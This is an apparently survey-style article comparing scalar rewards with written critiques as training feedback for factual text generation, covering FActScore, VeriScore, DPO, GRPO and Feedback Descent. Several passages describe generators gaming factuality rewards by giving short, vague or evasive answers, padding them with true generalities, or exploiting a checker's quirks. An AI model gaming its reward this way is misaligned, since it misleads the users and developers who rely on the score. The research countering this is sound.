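# Natural-language critiques and scalar scores as training feedback for factual text generation

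## Claims, scores and critiques

A large language model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and nothing in that process guarantees that the answer is true. A biography written by a model may be fluent but mix correct dates with invented ones. Developers reduce such errors partly by training the model further on feedback. The model being trained (the generator) writes answers, a person or another model (the evaluator) judges them, and an algorithm adjusts the generator's parameters to make better answers more likely.

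An evaluator can give its judgement as a scalar score, a single number for the answer or for some part of it. A score that training maximises is called a reward. The evaluator can instead write a critique, which is feedback in ordinary language that names a fault and may add the reason, the evidence and a correction. An evaluator that writes critiques is called a critic. Scores dominate current practice, largely because the standard algorithms take numbers as input. Factual text is a good place to study whether reducing feedback to a number loses information, because a factual answer can be split into short statements that are each right or wrong on their own.

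### Splitting and checking an answer

Most current methods derive from a procedure that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, applied to biographies written by chatbots. They split each answer into atomic facts, or claims, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information. A sentence was too large a unit because ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported information.

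They picked 183 people with Wikipedia pages and prompted three systems for a biography of each. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, drafted the list of claims, and human annotators corrected it. Other annotators then looked up each claim in the English Wikipedia and gave it a verdict: supported, not supported, or irrelevant to the prompt. A biography yielded 26 to 41 claims on average, and annotating one cost $4. The score of an answer $y$ is its factual precision:

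$$f(y)=\frac{\text{number of claims in } y \text{ that the source supports}}{\text{number of claims in } y}$$

Over the prompts that each system answered, InstructGPT reached 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which had a search engine, 71.5%.

Min and colleagues state that the formula assumes that no one would dispute whether the source supports a claim, that the source does not contradict itself, and that all claims matter equally. A wrong middle name therefore lowers the score as much as an invented criminal conviction. The formula also ignores recall, so an answer loses no points for omitting the most important fact about a person, and an answer with one safe claim can score 100%.

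Checking by hand costs $4 a biography, which is too expensive for training that needs verdicts on thousands of answers. Min and colleagues therefore automated the procedure. A language model splits the answer into claims, a retriever fetches relevant Wikipedia passages for each claim, and a model reads them and decides whether the claim is true or false. For each of the three systems, the best variant's score was within two percentage points of the human score. These scores are averages, though, so they can match even when the checker misjudges individual claims, if its errors cancel out. ChatGPT judged individual claims better than a smaller Llama-based checker, but its average was further from the human average for two of the three systems because most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims.

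The routine has remained in use through several generations of models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a version in which o3 lists the claims in an answer, and other instances of o3 check them in batches of ten by browsing the web, marking each one true, false or unsure. On the FActScore biography prompts, OpenAI found errors in 1.0% of the claims by gpt-5-thinking when it could browse, and in 3.7% when it could not. In a separate test on prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations, humans agreed with an automatic grader on 75% of claims, and where they disagreed, the grader tended to have correctly spotted an error that the humans missed.

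*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared five earlier pipelines that split an answer into claims, search for evidence and verify each claim. The pipelines ran between 16 and 107 searches per answer, many of them for overlapping evidence, whereas the paper's own checker, trained to handle related claims together, needed about three. Accuracy is a bigger concern than the number of searches. On a test set with human labels, the original FActScore pipeline accepted 47% of the unsupported claims, and the new checker still accepted 36%. These errors carry over into any score or critique based on the verdicts.

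Splitting text into claims seems to cause fewer problems than checking them, at least where researchers have looked closely. *VetScore* (2026), which presents a checker for veterinary answers, reports a manual review of 120 text segments that found splitting faults in 11, most of them minor. Correcting these faults changed the scores only slightly. *ElementCheck* (2026) is more critical of splitting. It cites earlier work in which how finely and faithfully text was split affected later verdicts, and it relies on elements of whole sentences instead.

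### A biography with two false claims

Take an invented botanist and an invented answer about her:

> Teodora Halvik was a botanist. She studied in Uppsala. She wrote a field guide to mosses. She won the Orrin Medal. She died in 1987.

Each sentence holds a single claim, which real answers rarely manage. Suppose that a search turns up an obituary and a library catalogue.

| Claim | What the sources contain | Verdict |
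|---|---|---|
| Halvik was a botanist | The obituary confirms it | Supported |
| She studied in Uppsala | The obituary confirms it | Supported |
| She wrote a field guide to mosses | The catalogue lists the book | Supported |
| She won the Orrin Medal | No source mentions the medal | Unverified |
| She died in 1987 | The obituary gives 1978 | Contradicted |

Both the medal and the year are false, but the evidence contradicts only the year. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, build this distinction into their verdicts. It matters for repair because evidence against a claim often contains the right answer, as the obituary does here. There is no correct fact to replace the medal, so the sensible repair is to delete the sentence. An unverified claim can also turn out to be true. When Min and colleagues reviewed 30 PerplexityAI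 claims labeled "not supported", 10% proved to be annotation errors, typically because the person's own Wikipedia page left the fact out.

The crudest feedback the generator could receive is one pass/fail bit, and this answer fails because it contains a false claim. Factual precision gives it 3/5, which ranks it above a worse answer, but the score would be the same if the claims about the mosses and Uppsala were the false ones. A list of five verdicts shows which claims are false. A critic could also say how to fix them: "Halvik died in 1978, not 1987, according to her obituary. No source mentions an Orrin Medal, so remove that sentence."

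Between the bit and the critique, two things have changed. One is granularity, whether the feedback concerns the whole answer or a single claim. The other is form, whether it consists of numbers or words. (A verdict from a fixed list counts as a number here, since 1, 0 and −1 would do the same job.) Each choice leaves the other open:

| | Numbers | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | Fail, or 3/5 | "Mostly sound, but some details are wrong." |
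| Single claim | 1, 1, 1, 0, −1 | "She died in 1978, not 1987. Remove the medal." |

If a generator trained on claim-level critiques beats one trained on whole-answer scores, the gain may come from the feedback being in words, or merely from its identifying which sentence was wrong. Only a comparison of critiques and scores at the same granularity can separate these two effects.

Even without critiques, scores can give more useful feedback when each applies to a small part of an answer. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* with an answer that wrongly states that water takes longer to boil at high altitude, then correctly explains that it boils there at a lower temperature. In the illustration, the false sentence receives −0.5 for factuality and the true one +0.5, while a conventional reward model gives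 the whole answer −0.35. In their experiments on long-form questions with reference passages, training on the finer scores outperformed training on whole-answer preferences for every type of error they tracked, including factual errors.

Whole-answer scores are still used, both as fractions and as binary values. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for example, compares its method with a factual-precision reward and a binary reward. Finer scores also have a limit. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* notes in a footnote that even a score at every step leaves out what went wrong and how to fix it. For example, the verdict "contradicted" does not give the correct year, 1978.

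### Three ways of updating the generator

A generator assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training changes its parameters, written $\theta$, to make some tokens more likely in a given context and others less likely. In the practitioner's book *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) sorts the main training methods by what they teach: supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and reinforcement learning against a program, such as a unit test, teaches judgement. Factual writing fits this scheme awkwardly because no program can settle whether a biography is true, so a pipeline of fallible models has to judge it instead.

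Supervised fine-tuning needs a target answer. The algorithm goes through the target token by token and raises the probability of each, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens before it, by minimising

$$L_{\text{SFT}}=-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the generator gives to the $t$-th token of the target. Feedback enters only through the choice of target. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, sampled ten answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest factual precision. A critique offers another route, since the generator can read it and write a revision, which then becomes the target. For Halvik, that would be a four-sentence biography with the year 1978 and no medal. Fine-tuning on it makes the medal less likely only indirectly, by making other words likelier in its place.

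Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, makes the rejection explicit. It works on a preference pair, two answers to one prompt of which one, $y_w$, carries the mark "better" and the other, $y_l$, "worse". Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed it as a shortcut. The older method first trained a reward model on human preferences and then ran reinforcement learning against that model, while DPO trains the generator on the pairs directly. For any answer $y$, let $g(y)$ be the gain in its log-probability during this stage of training:

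$$g(y)=\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the generator as it stood before this stage, so the gain is positive if training has made the answer likelier than it was. The loss for one pair is

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y_w)-g(y_l)]\big)$$

The loss falls when the better answer's gain increases relative to the worse answer's. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the gains into a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the generator may drift from the reference. At the start, both gains are 0 and $\sigma$ gives 0.5. As the generator learns to rank the pair correctly, that pair has less effect on training.

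The way the pair is built affects what DPO reinforces. The Halvik biography and its revision open with the same three sentences, which contribute equally to both halves of the formula and cancel. Training therefore acts only on what comes after, the medal and the year. Two biographies sampled independently would differ nearly everywhere, and DPO would reinforce accidental differences as well. Length is one such difference. More factual answers tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements, so a generator can learn brevity instead of accuracy. To guard against this, Chen and colleagues paired only answers whose lengths differed by at most about 10%.

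Group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, does without targets and pairs and needs only a score for each answer. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. The current generator writes a group of $N$ answers to one prompt, the evaluator gives each a score $R_i$, and the algorithm computes the advantage of each answer, its score minus the group average:

$$A_i = R_i-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}R_j$$

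Every token of answer $i$ then receives the same $A_i$. For a single update on fresh answers, and leaving out scaling constants, the parameters move in the direction

$$\sum_i \sum_t A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

which raises the probability of each token in an above-average answer and lowers it in a below-average one. The full algorithm also limits how much any one update can gain by shifting a token's probability, and it penalises drift from a reference model. The original version divided the advantage by the group's standard deviation and averaged over the length of each answer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argued that the first division gives questions unequal weight according to their difficulty and that the second biases training with respect to length. Chen and colleagues use the plain difference shown here.

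Suppose the Halvik biography, with a score of 0.6, is in a group with three others that score 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6. The average is 0.7 and the biography's advantage is −0.1, so training makes all five of its sentences less likely, including the three true ones. In a weaker group, with scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the same biography has an advantage of +0.2, and training reinforces the invented medal. If scores are pass/fail instead of fractions and every answer in a group contains a false claim, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

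GRPO can work despite this because the accidents tend to average out. Over many groups, biographies with an invented medal score lower than otherwise similar ones without it, so the medal's tokens are penalised on balance. Working out which parts of an answer earned or lost the score is called credit assignment, and GRPO does it by repetition. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a finer-grained variant of GRPO, in which each reasoning step gets a score and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward.

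Critiques are harder than scores to fit into these training methods. *DeepSeekMath* writes supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO as one formula, in which a coefficient scales how much training adjusts each token's log-probability. The coefficient is 1 in supervised fine-tuning, depends on how badly the generator still ranks the pair in DPO, and comes from the advantage in GRPO. Because the coefficient is always a number, a critique has to affect training in another way, by shaping the answers used for training or by becoming text that the generator reads or learns to predict.

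### Where researchers disagree

Chen and colleagues instead used GRPO with a reward based on factual precision. The share of unsupported claims fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six sets of fact-seeking prompts. On this view, a model can learn from scores alone which parts of its answers affect the reward, provided a fast checker can score enough answers.

In its post, Stanford AI Lab objects that evaluators have usually worked out what is wrong before they give a score, and that training then discards this reasoning. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, describe critiques as richer than a score and easier to obtain than a complete model answer. They use critiques to train generators to do better on a first attempt, when no critique is available. However, none of the experiments in either source measured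 the factual precision of long answers. Song and colleagues tested puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing, and the experiments in the Stanford post involved molecules, vector drawings and prompt optimisation.

Xie and colleagues combine critiques and scores, and test the combination on factual claims. Their evaluator writes a critique and a verdict for each claim. They use the critiques to guide revision of the answer, then rank the original and revised answers by their share of factual claims and use the ranking for supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

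The disagreement over critiques and scores is partly about effort. A score can be computed by tallying verdicts, while a person or a model has to write each critique. The disagreement is also about how much more a generator learns from "1978, not 1987" than from "3/5" once it has seen enough scores. Critiques may be unreliable too, because a critic can produce a fluent reason for a verdict that is wrong or that it reached on other grounds. A generator that learns from that reason may learn the mistake as well.

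## The case for scalar scores

Researchers who train on scores can grant that a critique of the Halvik biography carries more information than 3/5 and still argue that scores are easier to use in training. A pipeline of models can score thousands of answers with no person involved. GRPO depends on comparing and averaging scores, and written critiques can't be averaged. A score also comes from a formula, so developers can see what training will encourage and change the formula's weights if they dislike the result.

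A generator trained on scalar scores doesn't need to be able to use feedback. It writes answers, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A critique is only useful if the generator can understand it and revise its answer accordingly, which is hard for a small model or one that has only been pretrained.

### Ranking sampled answers

An early and much-cited example is FactTune, a method based on DPO that Tian, Mitchell and colleagues introduced in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023). They argue that ordinary training on text can favor a less truthful model. Suppose a model always answers "idk, probably Paris?" when asked where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. It is nearly always right, but its loss is very high whenever the training text words the answer differently. A model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and many cities, including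 wrong ones, gets a lower loss. A score for truthfulness represents the intended objective more directly.

Tian and colleagues sampled ten short biographies for each of 296 people and scored them with the automated version of FActScore. They formed a preference pair from every two biographies of the same person, marking the higher-scoring one as better and excluding ties. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so the 2,960 biographies yield up to 13,320 pairs. A professional fact-checker needs nine minutes per biography, so checking the same set by hand would take about 440 hours.

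Tuned this way, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 had a factual error rate 58% lower than Llama-2-chat on biographies of new people, and 40% lower on questions about new medical conditions. FactTune was also the only method compared that produced more correct statements and fewer incorrect ones than the fine-tuned model it started from. A variant that needed no reference text performed almost as well. In that variant, GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, a Llama model answered it 20 times, and the claim's score was the share of the most common answer.

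*Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) used several preference algorithms to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on factuality pairs from biographies. It reports that nearly all of the algorithms made new biographies more factual, but nearly all performed poorly on other material, such as open-ended information requests and questions with false premises.

Another weakness is that a preferred biography usually still contains false sentences, which DPO reinforces along with the true ones. *Mask-DPO* (2025) addresses this by using a model to label each sentence as correct or incorrect, then training only on the correct sentences of the better answer and the incorrect sentences of the worse one. These sentence-level scores improve credit assignment without written critiques.

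### Writing the objective down

FactTune collects its answers once, before training, so the pairs reflect only the mistakes the model made before it was trained. Chen and colleagues wanted to score the generator's new answers as training progressed. Their claim checker, VeriScore, searches Google for evidence and originally took about two minutes per answer, far too long for reinforcement learning. They cut the time to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel on 32 GPUs.

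Fast scoring also lets the generator find flaws in the score quickly. Raising the score without improving what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking, and the reward that Chen and colleagues designed has one term for each form of it that they expected:

$$R(y\mid x)=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\cdot\mathbb{1}(y\succ y_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $T$ is the number of claims in answer $y$, and $F$ is the number of those claims that the evidence supports. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead.

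The fraction is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. It discourages made-up claims, but a generator can raise it by saying little. The added 1 slightly offsets this, since a single true claim scores 1/2 and fifty score 50/51. The logarithm rewards additional supported claims at a diminishing rate, which lowers the score of short outputs relative to longer ones with the same precision.

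Rewarding detail encourages padding. In an early experiment by Chen and colleagues, a model answered the question "Who is Leon Wildes?" by calling him an immigration attorney, saying that details of his work were not readily available, and then listing many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored high on both precision and detail but was nearly useless. To discourage such answers, the last term of the reward adds $\mu$ if a judge model finds the new answer better than one written by the original generator.

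Consider a short answer with five claims, all supported, and a long one with fifty claims, of which forty are supported. With natural logarithms, the rewards are:

| Weights | Short answer (5 of 5) | Long answer (40 of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0, μ = 0 | 0.833 | 0.784 |
| λ = 0.01, μ = 0 | 0.851 | 0.821 |
| λ = 0.1, μ = 0 | 1.013 | 1.156 |
| λ = 0, μ = 0.1, and only the long answer beats the reference | 0.833 | 0.884 |

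Without the relevance bonus, the long answer scores higher than the short one once λ exceeds about 0.026. Whether it should is debatable, since it offers 35 more true claims and ten unsupported ones. But the formula specifies how to weigh true claims against unsupported ones and applies the same rule to every answer. A critic who calls one answer "too thin" and the next "too speculative" is also weighing them, but without a stated rule.

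Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on six benchmarks of long factual answers: LongFact, FAVA, AlpacaFact, Biography, and the hard portions of Factory and FactBench. Average precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, which corresponds to the 23.1-point fall in unsupported claims reported earlier. Supported claims per answer rose by 23%, from 23.5 to 29.0, and GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 54.4% of the time. DPO reached nearly the same precision, 67.8%, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time, so the advantage of online training over DPO was mainly in the usefulness of the answers.

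The model behind these headline figures used λ = 0, so its reward had no detail term at all. The ablations show why that was a reasonable choice:

| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Preferred to original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
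| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

Here, answers gained supported claims even when the reward was precision alone, although that reward was expected to make them very short. Adding the detail term without the relevance term improved both factual measures but made the answers worse, because the model padded them with true generalities. The relevance term did the most to keep answers useful. It is also the least transparent part of the formula, because it reduces a model's overall assessment of two texts to one bit.

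All of these figures come from automatic evaluators, with no human check. Chen and colleagues used different models for training and for the final evaluation, which reduces but does not remove the risk that the generator merely learned one checker's quirks.

### Partial credit or none

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* that fractional scores let a generator gain by changing its style in ways that sway a noisy checker, for example by moving an answer from 0.78 to 0.81. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward gives an answer 1 if nothing in it contradicts the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. A verifier model reads the whole answer beside passages from web pages that the team collected before training. It does not split the answer into claims, so it handles two to four times as many answers as a VeriScore reward in the same time.

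The Halvik biography scores 0 under this rule because the year 1987 is wrong. If the generator corrects the year but keeps the invented medal, the score becomes 1, since no source contradicts the medal. Factual precision would give that version 4/5. The binary rule thus fails to penalize invented claims that no source contradicts, but it also avoids penalizing true claims that the search failed to confirm. An answer of "I don't know" also scores 1.

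Training Qwen3-8B with a binary reward reduced the share of incorrect claims in long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%, compared with 40.6% for a VeriScore reward and 53.4% for DPO. The two rewards differed more in their effect on general chat quality. On AlpacaEval, where a model judges answers to everyday instructions, the binary reward barely changed the score (from 54.7 to 53.9), while the VeriScore reward lowered it to 42.2. With the binary reward, biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On short questions, wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%, largely because the model learned to abstain.

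This comparison is weak evidence against fractional scores. Chen, Asai and colleagues describe the rival reward as VeriScore and mention no relevance bonus. Chen and colleagues had seen a similar loss of quality when they left that bonus out, so its absence may explain the result. The ablations are better evidence. Rounding VeriScore to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5 still hurt chat quality, and so did asking the verifier for a rating from 0 to 10. A binary scale was evidently not enough by itself, and Chen, Asai and colleagues credit the combination of a binary scale and a judgement of the whole answer. Under this strict standard, every sampled answer gets the same score for many prompts, so the team did not try the binary reward with DPO.

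A direct comparison followed in 2026, when *Only Say What You Know* tested both rewards against its own method, calibration-aware generation. Its measure combines precision with the number of supported claims, relative to the number expected for the type of question, so a short and safe answer cannot do well. Averages over five benchmarks were:

| Generator | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward | Calibration-aware training |
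|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.60 | 59.93 | 59.73 | 63.23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.63 | 65.16 | 65.76 | 69.11 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.49 | 69.15 | 68.48 | 73.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.51 | 67.95 | 68.10 | 71.79 |

Results with the two rewards never differ by more than 0.7 points. Both rewards improve Llama by more than six points, and neither improves the smaller Qwen3 models much. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, also found little difference between the two kinds of score. A fractional reward was marginally better than an all-or-nothing one on the accuracy of individual claims, and its advantage was smaller on whole answers.

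The flat result for Qwen3-8B is hard to reconcile with the 24-point improvement that Chen, Asai and colleagues measured on the same model. The training prompts and checkers differed, and a team testing a rival's method has less reason to tune it carefully. The choice of measure does not explain the gap, because the combined score should also rise when a model makes fewer false claims and the number of true ones holds steady.

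Calibration-aware training, which also depends on scores, beat both rewards. VeriScore rates each step of the generator's reasoning by its share of supported claims, and a threshold converts the rating into the label "reliable" or "unreliable". GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer using only the reliable steps. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the generator to produce the reasoning, the labels and the trimmed answer. In a check of 1,000 rewritten answers, average precision rose from 67.8% to 79.8%, and GPT-5 classified 96% as containing nothing new. The result is evidence against using only a reward for the whole answer, but it is weaker evidence against scoring, since fine-grained scores determined what the rewriter should remove.

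### Short, vague and evasive answers

The standard objection to factuality scores is that the easiest way to avoid saying something false is to say less. An all-or-nothing reward strongly encourages this. If each claim a generator makes is true with probability 0.95, independently of the others, an answer with two claims is entirely true 90% of the time, and one with fifteen claims only 46% of the time. A score equal to the fraction of claims that are true would average 0.95 for both.

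Chen, Asai and colleagues counter this tendency by penalizing the generator for drifting away from the original model. When they set the penalty too low, the generator earned reward by writing very short, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty restored longer answers while keeping most of the factual gain. The method therefore preserves detail by keeping the generator close to the original model, because nothing in the reward itself encourages detail.

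Wang and colleagues removed the drift penalty and tried to build the request for detail into the reward. An answer earned 1 if the evidence supported every claim and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 if a judge found that it lacked detail. With the probabilities above, the two-claim answer would still earn 0.70 on average after the full deduction, compared with 0.46 for the detailed one. The deduction makes the detailed answer score higher only if the generator is almost never wrong. At 99% accuracy per claim, the two-claim answer averages 0.78 and the detailed one 0.86.

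Their generators were far less accurate than that. Before training, 28.7% of Qwen3-4B's claims on biographies were correct. Training raised this to 75.7%, while the number of claims per answer fell from 16.6 to 8.0. The trained Qwen3-4B models also declined to answer about 30% of the biography prompts.

Two replacements for the thinness penalty did no better. The first, a bonus for answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's, did not raise the number of claims, perhaps because the judge kept preferring the shorter and more accurate answers. The second rewarded the number of claims relative to the original answer. It made answers longer, but their accuracy was the lowest of all the versions tested. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers have to choose between short, accurate answers and more detailed ones that risk more errors.

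Vagueness is harder to detect than brevity, because a vague answer can be as long as a precise one. "Halvik worked in the sciences" is as well supported as "Halvik wrote a field guide to mosses", so a score that counts supported claims rates them equally. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, observed this kind of drift toward vagueness in a related task. Their models describe Qwen3-8B's internal activations in words, and many of the descriptions contain false claims about the text Qwen3-8B was processing.

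When Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims throughout training, the descriptions became vaguer and more hedged. One announcement about a Korean language programme mentioned Cornell gift cards. The ordinary model wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the model trained with the penalty described an academic event in a "likely university setting", which is true but would also fit thousands of other documents.

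The two researchers then applied the truth reward only for 50 extra steps after the 500 steps of ordinary training. Claims became substantially more accurate, while a judge's vagueness rating rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. The short duration may not fully explain this result, because the reward in this late phase was high for specific correct claims and almost zero for empty ones. The claims were about a text and a model's expectations of how it would continue, so the result applies to factual answers only by analogy.

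### Rewarding coverage

If evasive answers score well because omissions aren't penalized, a better score should penalize them. That requires a list of what the answer should contain. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) build this list from the generator's own answers. Before training, they sample eight answers to each question from the base model, split them into claims and check the claims against Wikipedia. They remove duplicates and trivia from the supported claims, which leaves a checklist of facts that the base model can already state. They also use the supported and refuted claims to train a small model that estimates whether a claim is true without looking anything up.

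During reinforcement learning, an evaluator marks each item on the checklist as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. With $C$, $X$ and $M$ as the three counts, the rewards for recall and precision are

$$R_{\text{recall}}=\frac{C}{C+X+M},\qquad R_{\text{precision}}=\frac{C}{C+X}$$

Suppose the checklist for Halvik contains her profession, her studies in Uppsala, the field guide and her death in 1978. The biography from earlier agrees with three items and contradicts one, so precision and recall are both 3/4. If the generator deletes the sentence about her death, precision rises to 1 and recall stays at 3/4. If it gives the correct year, both are 1. Correcting the year therefore earns more reward than deleting the sentence, provided the base model produced 1978 in at least one of its eight attempts. The invented medal is not on the checklist, so only the truth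 model can penalise it.

The best mixture in these experiments divided the factual weight among recall (a quarter), precision (a quarter) and the truth model's average rating (half), and added smaller terms for general quality, length and format. On Qwen2.5-14B, factual precision on biographies rose from 46.8% to 61.2%. On LongFact, recall rose from 0.614 to 0.776 and precision from 0.685 to 0.704, and a judge preferred the trained model's answers 94.6% of the time.

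The ablations by Li and colleagues show both failures. With the truth rating alone, precision on biographies reached 69.6%, but recall on LongWiki, a benchmark of long questions based on Wikipedia, fell from 0.661 to 0.369, and the judge preferred only 36.8% of the LongFact answers. With the checklist alone, recall on LongFact improved but precision fell slightly.

The preparation takes about 20 hours, after which scoring needs no web searches. Run in parallel, scoring took 2.0 seconds per answer, compared with 10.6 for FActScore and 10.9 for VeriScore. However, the model cannot learn anything new from a checklist drawn from its own answers. For example, if all eight samples wrongly give 1987, the correct year never enters the checklist.

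In customer support, the list of what to include can come from people. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, trained an agent to answer questions about a referral programme, using past replies by human operators. About a quarter of the factual claims in those replies lacked full support in the records available to the agent, so the team rewarded coverage of the verified claims only. Precision was the share of the agent's own claims that its retrieved evidence supported. On 500 held-out conversations, different ways of combining the two gave:

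| Reward | Text answers flagged (%) | Customer's need addressed (%) | Conversations given a text answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision alone | 24.8 | 61.8 | 77.6 |
| Coverage alone | 76.7 | 86.8 | 81.2 |
| F1 of precision and coverage | 32.5 | 68.3 | 81.2 |
| Final reward | 8.6 | 71.5 | 88.9 |

A flag means that a judge found an unsupported or distorted statement, or a breach of the company's rules. Rewarding precision alone made the agent evasive, and it gave short replies and transferred conversations to human operators unnecessarily. Rewarding coverage alone encouraged it to repeat whatever an operator might have said. Rewarding F1, the harmonic mean of the two, gave results in between. F1 also gave the agent little reason to be accurate when coverage was low. At a coverage of 0.2, raising precision from 0.5 to 1 lifts F1 only from 0.29 to 0.33.

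Stoianov and colleagues therefore replaced F1 with $p\,(0.3+0.7c)$, where $p$ is precision and $c$ is coverage, adjusted for whether the reply addresses the customer's need. In the same example, the value rises from 0.22 to 0.44. The change reduced the share of flagged answers from 17.2% to 12.3%, with a bonus for consulting the right documents and a penalty for breaking rules held constant.

The next improvement came from support-quality assessors, who reviewed 674 answers and commented on errors, such as confusing the person who sent an invitation with the friend who received it. The team turned the recurring complaints into 14 yes-or-no checks and kept ten. Replacing the earlier rule penalty with these checks and a penalty for missing the customer's need cut flagged answers from 12.3% to 8.1%. It also raised the share of customers whose need the agent addressed from 60.5% to 70.5%, and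 the share of conversations with a text answer from 78.2% to 89.3%. A later penalty for overlong and malformed output produced the final figures in the table.

In a nine-day trial with real customers, the agent trained with the final reward closed 84.4% of conversations without a human operator, and experts found critical errors in 0.9% of its reviewed conversations. A version trained to imitate GPT-5.5 closed 82.2%, with critical errors in 3.1% of those reviewed. A third version, whose reward favoured answers in the style of operator templates, closed only 78.6%, although it had beaten the final agent on that style in 74.2% of decided comparisons.

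The customer-support results support the view that better-designed scores can reduce evasion, at least where developers can list what a good answer contains and keep correcting the scoring formula. Although the agent learned only from scores, its developers used written comments to identify some of the faults the formula should penalise.

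## The case for critiques: learning from revised answers and from comments

The developers of the customer-support agent had to turn their assessors' remarks into a formula before the agent could learn from them. Researchers who favour critiques question whether this step is necessary, since a language model can read the remarks directly.

### What a number leaves out

Stanford AI Lab uses a cake to illustrate the information that a score leaves out. A judge likes the shavings and the ganache but wants far more cherries, and writes down only "4/5". The baker learns only that this cake did better than one that scored 3, and may have to bake many more to discover that the judge wants more cherries. A generator trained with reinforcement learning has the same problem.

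The post argues that written feedback takes little extra effort because evaluators, like the judge who knew about the cherries, have "already done the reasoning" and only need to write it down. That effort matters least when each attempt takes a long time. A research agent may spend 5 to 30 minutes on a task and leave a log of every search and error, but standard training reduces all of it to one number.

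Stanford AI Lab argues that finer scores would not solve this because they still don't show how to fix the error. A low score on "She died in 1987" doesn't identify the correct year, even though the checker had the obituary when it judged the sentence. Training can reinforce 1978 only after the generator happens to write it, and a model that knows nothing about Halvik may not do so in a hundred attempts. The post adds that step-by-step scores are hard to design and prone to reward hacking.

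This argument is strong for the year but weak for the medal. A critic can only ask for the medal sentence to be removed, and a low score also pushes the generator to remove it. Critiques should therefore help most with contradicted claims, where the evaluator has the right answer, and least with unverified ones.

### Feedback Descent

Lee, Boen and Finn (2025), in *Feedback Descent*, turned the argument into a procedure for improving a piece of text, such as a prompt, the code for a drawing or the written formula of a molecule. It repeats four steps:

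1. A language model proposes a new version of the text.
2. An evaluator compares it with the best version so far and returns a preference and a written reason.
3. If the new version wins, it becomes the best so far. The reason goes on a list either way.
4. The model reads the best version and the whole list, then proposes again.

Lee and colleagues compare the written reasons to a gradient, because they indicate how to improve an answer and not just how good it is. They prove that, under idealised assumptions, a search guided by such directions converges at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, while a search given only "better" or "worse" slows down exponentially as dimensions are added. They offer the proof as motivation, since real critiques are approximate and sometimes contradict each other.

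Their most informative experiment was on molecules. The score combined drug-likeness with a simulation of how strongly the molecule binds to a target protein. Averages over six proteins were:

| Feedback the model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full written feedback | 9.908 |
| Only whether the new molecule was better | 8.168 |
| None (independent attempts) | 8.127 |
| Written feedback that belonged to other molecules | 7.805 |

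Feedback limited to "better" or "worse" barely improved on independent attempts. Misplaced feedback led to worse results than no feedback, so an unreliable critic may be worse than none. The benefit of full feedback over the binary signal ranged from 0.36 points on one protein to 4.76 on another.

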